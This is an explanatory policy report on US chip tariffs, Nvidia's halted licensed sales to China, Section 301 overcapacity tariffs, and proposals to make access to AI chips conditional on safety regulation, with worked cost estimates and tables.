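Nvidia gave up on selling licensed AI chips to China in November 2026. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang stepped down that month, told analysts on the 17th that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in its third quarter and expected no more such sales, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Those sales made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which ran from late July to 25 October. Nvidia's August forecast had included no data-centre sales to China.

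Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but that may be a coincidence, since CNAS was counting H200-equivalents and had to guess at American sales. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that approving one chip in four did not look careless.

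Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published the amount of duty paid. At $30,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion amount to about 80,000 chips, and a duty of $7,500 on each would have raised about $600 million.

| | Chips | Duty at $7,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3.4 million | $25.5 billion |
| The United States approved | 879,868 | $6.6 billion |
| Beijing reportedly approved in January | over 400,000 | over $3 billion |
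| Nvidia sold from late July to October | about 80,000 | about $0.6 billion |

The $600 million is probably closer to the maximum for those sales than to the middle of the range, because a lower customs value or a temporary bond would reduce it. The few chips Nvidia shipped before the quarter began and any sales by AMD would add a little. Either way, the United States collected perhaps a tenth of what its approvals would have allowed.

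Chinese companies were getting far more computing power by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries, where the duty did not apply. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on rented computing to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Even the lower figure is more than four times what licensed sales would total in a year at the third quarter's rate. A Chinese developer that could rent a newer chip in Malaysia had little reason to pay an extra $7,500 for an H200 and then ask Beijing for permission to use it.

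Nvidia's decision left the January rule and the duty in place. AMD can still apply to sell the MI325X, and Nvidia could return if its new management reversed the decision. The Senate Banking Committee has arranged for Huang and Lutnick to testify about the sales.

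## The US tariff on imported chips and servers

The 25 percent duty on H200s bound for China comes from a proclamation that covers every H200 entering the United States, but importers owe nothing on almost all of the chips that stay in the country. The Trump administration calls this duty the first phase. It has spent much of 2026 preparing a second phase, which could tax the servers in American data centres, but has not imposed it as of early December.

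### The exempt uses

The proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips from the tariff for seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others.

Some of the definitions are broad. A "startup", for example, is any emerging growth company under American securities law, which can have revenue of up to about $1.2 billion a year. The definition of a data centre is much stricter, covering only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, enough to run roughly 75,000 H100s.

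A large bank that wants H200s for its own 5-megawatt data centre is too big for the startup exemption and probably qualifies for none of the others, so it would owe $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. It would owe nothing on Nvidia's more powerful B200, because that chip is above both of the duty's performance windows.

The duty also covers any server that contains a covered chip, and it applies to the value of the whole machine. The three customs codes it covers are for computers and their parts. *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), a customs broker's guide, points out that the duty doesn't cover loose chips that enter under the code for integrated circuits.

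An importer claims an exemption by choosing a heading on its customs form. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists one heading that carries the 25 percent duty and eight that carry none. One of the eight is for goods outside the performance windows, which the manufacturer's specifications can prove. The other seven depend on how the goods will be used, and White & Case found no instructions on how to prove that. Gastelum recommends a statement for each shipment, signed before it arrives by the person who decides how the company will use the chips. That person rarely handles customs forms, so many companies may not have this record when an official asks for it.

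A false claim is easiest to catch when the chips go on to China, because the exporter also needs a licence and officials can compare the two sets of papers. Officials have no licence to compare against when a chip moves from a large data centre in Ohio to a small one in Indiana.

### How $143 billion of imports escaped

The 25 percent duty would have raised about $36 billion if it had applied to all $143.2 billion of computer imports in the first half of 2026. Hsiao says these imports avoided the duty because of the data-centre exemption.

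The performance windows probably mattered at least as much. A server full of B200s falls outside them and owes no duty, even if its owner qualifies for no exemption, and many of the computers in the total contain no AI chip. Importers file exempt products and products outside the windows under different headings, so the customs service could calculate each group's share of the total, but it doesn't appear to have published the split.

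If the government removed the data-centre exemption and changed nothing else, the duty would apply to servers with H200s or AMD's MI325X, which are no longer the chips that the largest buyers want most. To tax the newest machines, the government would also have to widen the windows.

### The planned second phase

In December 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, recommended imposing tariffs in two phases. The first would be narrow, while the government negotiated with other countries, and the second would be broader, "at a rate of duty that is significant". An offset programme would reduce the tariff for companies that invest in American chip production. White & Case notes that any expansion needs a new proclamation.

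The proclamation required Lutnick to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that the President could decide whether to change the duty. According to The Next Web, the government had not published the report by late August.

That same week, Politico reported that the administration was considering tariffs on laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers as well as chips. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, Commerce officials had said privately that January's exemptions might not carry over, and were also discussing a phase-in period. Politico's anonymous sources warned that the plan could still change substantially.

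Lutnick confirmed the outline on 2 September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that he promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" tariff, under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that don't build there should expect to pay. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* calls the planned tariff broad. He may have meant both, since a tariff can cover most chips and still exempt companies that produce in the United States.

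The offset Lutnick prefers, according to Politico's sources, would let each company import a quantity of chips duty-free, up to the amount it has committed to produce in the United States:

duty = rate × (imports − committed US production)

Suppose a company imports $6 billion of chips a year and the tariff rate is 25 percent. With no American production, it owes $1.5 billion. If it commits to making $2 billion of chips a year in Arizona, it owes 25 percent of the remaining $4 billion, or $1 billion. The commitment saves it $500 million a year, which works like a 25 percent subsidy on the Arizona output.

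The formula gives as large an allowance for a promised factory as for a finished one, so officials would need some way to recover the duty from a company that never built its factory. They would also have to decide whether the allowance belongs to Nvidia, TSMC or the company that imports the server. If it belongs to TSMC, someone would have to trace each server's chips back to TSMC.

### A second legal route

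The administration has opened another route to tariffs on electronics. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unfair foreign trade practices after an investigation. It requires a finding against each country, and rates can differ by country, whereas a Section 232 tariff needs only a national security finding and can apply to a product from everywhere.

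On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that lead to "structural excess capacity", meaning factories that keep producing more than buyers want. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the countries had weakened American manufacturing through subsidies and low wages (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026). China called overcapacity "a false issue" (Stan, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, 2026).

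The draft Section 301 tariffs on Taiwan would exempt nearly all computing hardware. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the exemptions cover servers, processing units, networking equipment and integrated circuits, whatever their use. The exemptions are for goods that the United States can't easily buy elsewhere or that could damage the wider economy if taxed. In its report on Taiwan, USTR says that the harm from Taiwanese policy is especially clear in electronics and semiconductors, but the draft would exempt most of that trade.

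Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A Taiwanese company could send a finished server rack containing $100,000 of cooling equipment to Texas duty-free. If it sent the same equipment to a Texas factory that builds racks, the importer could owe $15,000 at the proposed 15 percent rate. This would give the factory a reason to leave the US, even though the tariff is meant to bring manufacturing there.

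The economics behind the findings is also contested. According to Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026), the government's test compares the share of the world's factory capacity in use, 75 to 76 percent, with a benchmark of about 80 percent taken from research on steel. That benchmark fits AI chips badly, because buyers have been waiting for them all year. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* (2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gundermann argues that the tariffs would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity. Greer's office answered on 2 December with a list of supporters from American industry, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026).

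So little of this is law yet:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25 percent duty on the H200 and MI325X | In force since 15 January |
| Exemptions for US use | In force |
| Broader chip and server tariff | Under discussion, with no proclamation |
| Section 301 tariffs over excess capacity | Proposed, with comments due by 5 January 2027 and hearings from 25 January |

### The $180 billion estimate

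The most quoted figure for the cost of taxing data-centre hardware comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In June, CCIA estimated the cost at $90 billion a year. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published on 23 October, doubled that estimate to about $180 billion, or 0.56 percent of American output, with 474,000 jobs at risk. The new estimate assumes larger investment plans and covers 2027 to 2031.

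CCIA estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers works like a 15.6 percent tax on building data centres. This implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62 percent of a data centre's cost and that the buyer pays the whole tariff. That share is believable, since a 2025 article by Webster and Yin for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites research that puts chips and other server parts at about half the cost of developing AI models. A 25 percent tariff on half the cost would add about 12 percent to the total.

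The assumption that buyers pay the whole tariff is weaker. Nvidia has high margins and could absorb part of it. CCIA itself argues that supply can't keep up with demand. When supply is fixed for a while, the price depends mostly on what customers are willing to pay, so a tariff comes partly out of the seller's profit. Nvidia could send the chips to other countries instead, but Americans buy so many that it would struggle to replace all those customers. If sellers absorbed half the tariff, the effective tax would be 7.8 percent, and the rest of the estimate would shrink roughly in proportion.

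CCIA then says the tax would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk over five years. That is $180 billion a year, so the headline cost appears to be the lost investment. Lost investment is a poor measure of what a country loses, for two reasons.

Much of the money would have gone abroad. If 62 percent of a data centre's cost is imported equipment, about $112 billion of the $180 billion would have paid for imports, which don't count towards American output. Some of that money comes back to American designers such as Nvidia. The other $68 billion or so would have been spent on American goods and services such as construction and power equipment.

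The other is that the workers and money behind a cancelled data centre don't disappear. The loss is the difference between what the data centre was worth and what it would have cost. A company that cancels a project because of a 15.6 percent tax must have expected it to be worth less than 15.6 percent more than its cost. If these projects were worth 7.8 percent more on average, the annual loss is:

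½ × 15.6 percent × $180 billion = about $14 billion

| Measure | Per year |
|---|---|
| Investment that CCIA says is at risk | $180 billion |
| The part spent in the United States | $68 billion |
| Loss to the economy by the textbook method | $14 billion |
| Duty collected, at the first half's pace of imports | up to $72 billion |

The $14 billion figure could be too low because it leaves out benefits to anyone other than the company that builds the data centre. Those benefits could be large if cheap computing helps hospitals and laboratories make discoveries, but CCIA would need to argue for that directly.

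None of this makes the estimate dishonest, and CCIA publishes its main assumptions. Its members would pay the tariff, so they have good reason to study it and equally good reason to prefer a large number. CCIA wants the government to keep the data-centre exemption, extend it to sites under 100 megawatts and apply it to any Section 301 tariffs. There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate of the same tariff. Webster and Yin don't give a total, but they similarly argue that tariffs on friendly suppliers would raise costs for American AI companies and lower them for Chinese ones.

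### The case for making chips at home

The administration bases its argument more on security than on cost. According to the proclamation, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. Missiles, power grids and pacemakers depend on chips. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of the advanced supply, and no company has much reason to pay to protect the whole country from that.

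Insurance against a blockade of Taiwan might justify a loss of $14 billion a year, but it is unclear whether the tariff would provide any. New chip factories take years to build, and AI companies would pay the tariff in the meantime. Taxing servers encourages companies to assemble them in the US, which does little good in a blockade if the chips still come from Taiwan. Webster and Yin favour the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. A subsidy costs the Treasury money, but it doesn't make a data centre in Virginia more expensive than one in Canada.

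TSMC had committed $165 billion to the United States by mid-2025, and the South Korean company SK Hynix is building a memory plant in Indiana. Supporters of the tariff can cite these investments, but TSMC made its commitment before the Section 232 duty on chips existed, when demand for AI chips was already enormous. The threat of a tariff may have helped, but it's hard to say how much. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who doubt that tariffs alone will move much of the industry. Ma writes for the state-owned Global Times, and China would like American chip policy to fail, but Webster and Yin say much the same.

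### What the suppliers face

The January duty did little direct harm to the countries that make America's computing hardware. They are more exposed to the second phase, and several negotiated over it before it was written.

Taiwan has the most detailed terms. In January 2026 the Commerce Department announced a trade and investment agreement with Taiwan. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* treats the agreement as part of the tariff strategy. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. In return, a company building an American chip factory could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the factory was finished.

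The company above has $6 billion of imports and $2 billion of planned American output. If officials measured capacity by value, it could import $5 billion duty-free while building its factory and $3 billion afterwards. At 25 percent, its duty would rise from $250 million a year to $750 million when the factory opened. Both amounts are less than the $1 billion it would owe under Lutnick's one-for-one formula. But the increase would give the company a reason to delay finishing, so the Commerce Department has to approve the length of the construction period and hold companies to it.

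In November 2025 South Korea settled for a statement that the United States intended to give Korean chips terms no worse than those it offered any country with at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. The promise matters most for Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the memory used in AI chips. Much of that memory goes to Taiwan and reaches the United States inside another company's product, so a tariff on servers could hurt Korean sales even if Korean chips entered duty-free.

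These deals also shaped the Section 301 proposals. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports a draft ceiling of 15 percent for Taiwan and South Korea, including the ordinary customs duty. If a product's customs duty is already 3 percent, the new tariff would add 12 percentage points. Some Taiwanese goods have also faced a separate 10 percent Section 301 duty since July, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said at the time that the final rate would depend on the excess-capacity case, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). Newsroom America says USTR took existing duties into account, so the new tariff would not simply be added to the 10 percent duty.

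| Supplier | Main role in AI hardware | Draft Section 301 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced chips and servers | 15 percent |
| South Korea | Memory | 15 percent |
| Malaysia | Chip packaging and testing | 18 percent |
| Mexico | Server assembly | No finding yet |

Mexico may have the most to lose from a tariff on servers. Webster and Yin found that it was the largest supplier of processors and circuit assemblies to the United States by value, ahead of Taiwan, because so many companies assemble servers there. North America's free-trade agreement might not protect it. Gastelum notes that the January duty applies in full even to goods eligible for free-trade treatment, and the second phase could include the same rule.

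CCIA argues that Mexico's exports have grown because of rising prices. The number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that a tariff would only push prices up further. But the rise in value largely reflects a shift from ordinary servers to AI servers. A unit in 2025 can be far more powerful than one in 2019, so the number of units is a poor measure of how much computing power Mexico supplies.

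For Malaysia, the danger is partly political. Within weeks of President Trump threatening tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, Xi Jinping visited Malaysia, Vietnam and Cambodia and left with agreements that included a call for more cooperation with Malaysia on AI. Webster and Yin warn that tariffs could make such countries less willing to enforce American export controls. The United States now wants Malaysia's help keeping chips from China while proposing an 18 percent tariff on Malaysian goods. If Malaysia's exemptions resemble Taiwan's, the tariff would spare most of its electronics, but Malaysia might still resent it.

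### Why this is protection

A border adjustment and a tariff can both add 25 percent to the price of an imported chip. They differ in how they treat a chip made at home. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 from Taiwan and $34,000 from a factory in Arizona:

| | From Taiwan | From Arizona | A buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $30,000 | $34,000 | Taiwan |
| 25 percent tariff on imports | $37,500 | $34,000 | Arizona |
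| 25 percent tax on all chips, with a matching import charge | $37,500 | $42,500 | Taiwan |

Under the tariff the buyer pays $4,000 more than before, the government collects nothing, and the Arizona factory gets the sale. Under the tax with a matching charge, the buyer still chooses the cheaper chip and the government collects $7,500.

The United States has no equivalent tax on chips made in Arizona, so the entire 25 percent duty is protection. The offsets are further evidence of this, because they lower a company's duty based on where it builds factories rather than on tax already paid abroad.

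Congress could turn the tariff into a border adjustment by taxing chips made in Arizona at the same rate. That would remove the advantage the administration wants to give them.

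## Proposals to tie chip access to AI safety rules

Several researchers propose using border controls on chips to get other countries to regulate dangerous AI. Existing measures have other purposes. Chip tariffs are meant to bring factories home, and American export licences depend on who the buyer is and where the chips might end up, not on whether the buyer's government has AI safety rules. Under the most ambitious of these proposals, a country without such rules could not import advanced chips in large numbers.

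### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agreement would do the same for AI chips. It would need only a few active members at first, because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making the chips.

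A new International AI Agency would decide which countries comply. To comply, a country would have to track its advanced chips and regulate its AI developers to the agency's standards. Belfield expects such regulation to develop from four duties. Developers would notify the government before their largest training runs, describe their protections against theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. Later, developers might also need government approval before starting a run and before releasing the model.

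A country that failed could try again once it had fixed its rules. In the meantime it would fall behind quickly, because chips improve so fast that a stockpile is soon out of date. Phones and ordinary computers would be unaffected. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be affected.

The agreement would be the last of several steps. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record every sale in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Random audits would follow, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips. Finally, members would refuse chips to countries outside the scheme. The early steps would also help enforce existing export controls, so governments could take them without deciding on the last one.

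### Compute havens

Belfield expects chip-producing countries to join mainly because they share a concern about the risks of the most powerful AI. Belfield also gives a narrower reason, the threat of a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. Belfield argues that countries that regulate AI would not supply chips to a country that undercut both their safety rules and their industries.

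Safety rules can also cause leakage. Suppose they add $50 million to the cost of a training run, and a developer avoids them by moving to a haven. A $50 million border charge on the finished model would remove the cost advantage of moving, but the model could still be dangerous. If criminals steal it and use it for cyberattacks, they can harm the regulated countries even if the developer never sells anything there. Withholding chips from the haven deals with both the cost advantage and the danger.

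The argument assumes that the countries that control the chips themselves regulate AI strictly. Belfield started from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A strict agency might have to refuse certification to the country that designs most of the chips.

### Permits weighted by risk

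Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market instead of a yes-or-no test. A regulator would cap the computing used in high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a better rating would reduce the permits owed:

permits owed = training compute × risk multiplier

The allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose have no such multiplier.

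Christoph gives no numbers, so suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $200,000, or about 29 cents per H100-hour. Three developers each train a model with 10²⁶ operations:

| Safeguards | Multiplier | Permits owed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 80 | $16 million |
| Average | 1.0 | 100 | $20 million |
| Weak | 1.5 | 150 | $30 million |

The developer with weak safeguards could save $14 million on this run by earning the best rating, so it would have a financial incentive to spend up to that much on safety. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

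The multiplier also means that the cap limits computing weighted by risk. If the regulator issues 10,000 permits, developers with strong safeguards can use them for 12,500 units of computing, but developers with weak ones can use them for only about 6,700. A safety regulator probably wants to limit risk in this way, but total computing could still grow under the cap.

Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished models. It scales each model's training compute by how independently the model can act and how widely it is connected to other systems. The connection factor has a minimum, so a powerful model doesn't count as harmless just because its developer currently keeps it isolated.

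### Charging models trained elsewhere

A developer outside the market would owe no permits, so the market would need a border charge when the developer sold its model inside:

charge = (compute × multiplier × permit price) − permit costs paid abroad

An outside developer that refused an evaluation could receive a default multiplier of, say, 2, and would then owe $40 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If it accepted an evaluation and earned a multiplier of 0.8, it would owe $16 million, or $6 million if it had already paid $10 million for permits at home. Christoph doesn't propose such a charge but does suggest that countries recognise one another's audits, which would make the charge much easier to calculate.

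The regulator would have to decide whether these importers buy from the same limited pool of permits as domestic developers. If they did, each foreign model would leave fewer permits for domestic developers. The EU avoids this problem by selling importers separate certificates at the market price, and a compute market could do the same.

The charge would still miss developers that never sell in the market. It would also let a rich company pay to sell a dangerous model, which is hard to defend if the danger is catastrophic. The EU's AI Act takes the simpler approach of keeping non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this with a treaty proposal by Trager and colleagues that uses trade as the incentive to join. A ban is better suited to models that nobody should sell, while a charge is better suited to models that are acceptable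 but could be safer.

### Quotas at the factory

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the number of chips made, as well as limiting their use as permits do. Governments would be able to halt any training run above a set size. A "Chip Producers Alliance" of countries would agree on how many high-performance chips to make each year and divide that number among their manufacturers.

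A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a threshold, and would log each batch in a digital ledger that inspectors could compare with the factory's output and shipments. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose access to chipmaking machines and software. Exporters would need a licence for each sale, and each buyer would have its own quota. These rules would be stricter than Biden's country caps, which limited where chips went but let Nvidia sell as many as it could make.

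The scheme is partly modeled on OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and like OPEC it could benefit the sellers. Suppose customers want 10 million chips at $30,000 each, and a quota of 8 million raises the price to $40,000. Chipmakers' revenue would rise from $300 billion to $320 billion, even though they would make fewer chips. If governments auctioned the right to make each chip, they could collect up to $10,000 per chip, or $80 billion. Without an auction, customers would pay that extra money to chipmakers such as Nvidia.

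A quota also doesn't limit the use of chips that already exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A company with one million H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the largest runs, in roughly a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore combine quotas with limits built into the hardware.

### Nordhaus's climate club

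All these schemes need countries to join, but countries have a reason to stay out, because a country that adopts safety rules bears their costs while much of the benefit goes to others. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) studies the same problem in climate policy. In a simple version of the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a tonne of carbon. With ten equal countries, each price is a tenth of the right level.

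Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Unlike the charge under CBAM, the tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to get governments to join. Sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, but a modest tariff can benefit the club by pushing down the prices that foreign exporters charge.

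Nordhaus tested this in a model of 15 regions that decide whether to join according to their own economic interest:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any tested | None | No region joins |
| $25 | 3 percent | The club achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 5 percent | It achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | Up to 10 percent | It achieves little except at the highest tariffs |

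At $100, cutting emissions costs so much that most countries would rather pay the tariff. The model also assumes that non-members don't retaliate, which would require a change in trade law.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) finds that a climate club works even when non-members can retaliate. The club achieved 33 percent of the best possible cut in emissions when the EU founded it alone, and 68 percent when the United States and China were also founders. Carbon border taxes without a club achieved only 3.4 percent, because they don't cover goods that a country makes and uses at home, and because they lower energy prices, which leads other countries to burn more fuel. A compute border charge would probably have both weaknesses, since it would not cover AI that a country trains for its own use, and any fall in demand for chips would make them cheaper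 for everyone else.

### A club with one main supplier

AI computing is much more concentrated than carbon emissions. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Stanford HAI's count, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

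The threat of losing access to American chips is powerful against most countries, since a country like Brazil or Saudi Arabia would have trouble replacing them. Withholding chips also reduces the danger even if the country still refuses to adopt the safety rules, because it has less hardware for training AI. Under a tariff like Nordhaus's, a country could pay the tariff on its other exports and keep training any model it liked.

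Nobody can withhold Nvidia's chips from the United States. The Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that make them, and South Korea could stop supplying the memory, but both countries depend on the United States for their defence. By Nordhaus's simple formula, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would take about a quarter of the precautions that would be best for the world. A compute club could do little to make it take the rest of them.

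China is difficult for the opposite reason, because it already can't buy the best chips and refusing them would add no new penalty. Access could be offered as a reward, but Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the H200s that Washington approved. The club's threat therefore works best on countries that do little of the most dangerous training.

Refusing to sell chips can also be expensive for the club, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns of the effect on the American chip industry. At the previous example's margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would lose $22,500 of profit on each $30,000 chip it couldn't sell. It loses almost nothing when other customers are waiting for the same chip, as they are in 2026, but a glut would make the policy much less popular.

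Partial membership may also be less useful for a chip club than for a carbon club. If countries with 90 percent of emissions cut them by half, the world gets 90 percent of the benefit of everyone doing so. But a single reckless AI training run could cause a catastrophe, even if countries with 90 percent of AI computing train safely. Nordhaus notes that sudden, very large damages would raise different questions for a club's design. The most important agreement would be between the United States and China, and a chip club cannot force them to reach one.

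### What inspectors could check

Such an agreement would depend on checking whether each side kept its word. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, who is using them, and whether anyone has hidden a large training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some of the main ones are:

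| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a site holds a large cluster | Visits and power records | Usable now |
| Who rents the chips | Identity checks by cloud companies | Near-term |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to a server | Near-term |
| How much computing a chip has done | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research |
| How a developer trained a model | Cryptographic records of the training | Needs research |

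A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometres away, would take at least 58 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

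The H100's manufacturer already fuses secret keys into each chip, and the chip can produce a signed report that lets an outsider check its firmware. But Ansari says this protection doesn't yet cover work spread over many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them.

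A treaty would depend most on the methods that still need research. Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for the new chips to become widespread. Work that began in 2026 would finish around 2032 to 2034, or later. Ansari estimates that by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, or 2036 in the optimistic one, chip manufacturing will have spread too widely for a few countries to impose such features.

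Until then, certification would have to rely on visits, power records and invoices. Developers could try to hide a training run by splitting it up. Ansari recounts a calculation that training BLOOM, an older model, could have looked like 58 separate small jobs. Cloud companies would have to compare records to notice. Nobody has shown that software for recognising AI training works against a customer trying to fool it.

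A government could also physically alter its own chips. Ansari argues that the hardware need only leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, not make tampering impossible. That seems a reasonable standard, since altering thousands of chips one by one would be very expensive. A back door added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### A cartel of rich states

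Critics object that countries with the chips would write the rules for everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced a similar complaint for decades, because it lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that even France's AI commission thought Biden's executive order helped reinforce American dominance. It predicts that newer AI powers such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore will be reluctant to join an American-led scheme.

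Belfield concedes the resemblance but points out that, unlike existing export controls, the agreement would let China regain access to chips by adopting safety rules. The agency would also have a duty to share AI's benefits. Christoph proposes spending some of the permit revenue on auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

These replies would be stronger if the excluded countries helped write the rules. A small club can agree faster, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that it may find other countries harder to recruit later. Nordhaus would excuse poor countries from the climate club until they reached middle income. The same exemption for compute would draw data centres to those countries. Exempting small amounts of computing would be safer and would still spare most poor countries.

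### Smuggling and rival chips

Any ban on chip sales gives the excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield argued in 2024 that both incentives already existed, that smuggling was limited, and that China was years or decades from making competitive chips.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A chip registry could help explain such gaps.

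Belfield's claim about rival chips has held up better. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But a permanent agreement would give many more countries a reason to buy from Huawei or invest in alternatives, which would weaken the threat the club depends on.

### Compute as a measure of danger

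All these schemes begin by measuring computing power, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls only "a very imperfect proxy for risk". More compute usually makes a model more capable, but risk also depends on how well the model is protected. Developers also keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute. Stanford HAI describes a model nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4 that matches it on several benchmarks.

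A developer could exploit this gap by training a large model in a country with no limits, keeping it private, and using its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The smaller model would have much of the larger one's ability and might need no permits.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. Officials can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders can check the figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also revise the threshold when a new model reaches the same performance with less compute.

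This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts, but a weaker reason to charge by the operation. Christoph's multiplier is meant to adjust the charge for danger, but regulators would then depend on safety evaluations, which are much harder to check than a count of chips. The incentive to influence the evaluators would be large, since in the example above lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save $14 million on a single run.

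## How border charges compare with export controls

A government that wants fewer AI chips to reach a rival can charge for each chip or limit how many it lets through. American policy on sales to China does both. Among the measures now in force, only the EU's carbon charge matches a tax at home:

| Measure | What it charges or limits | Who pays | Who keeps the money | Matching home tax? | Status in December 2026 |
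|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon border charge | Carbon emitted in making imports | EU importers | The EU and its members | Yes | In force |
| Compute tax with a border charge | Chips, chip-hours or tokens | Customers or their suppliers | The customer's country | Yes | Tax proposals only |
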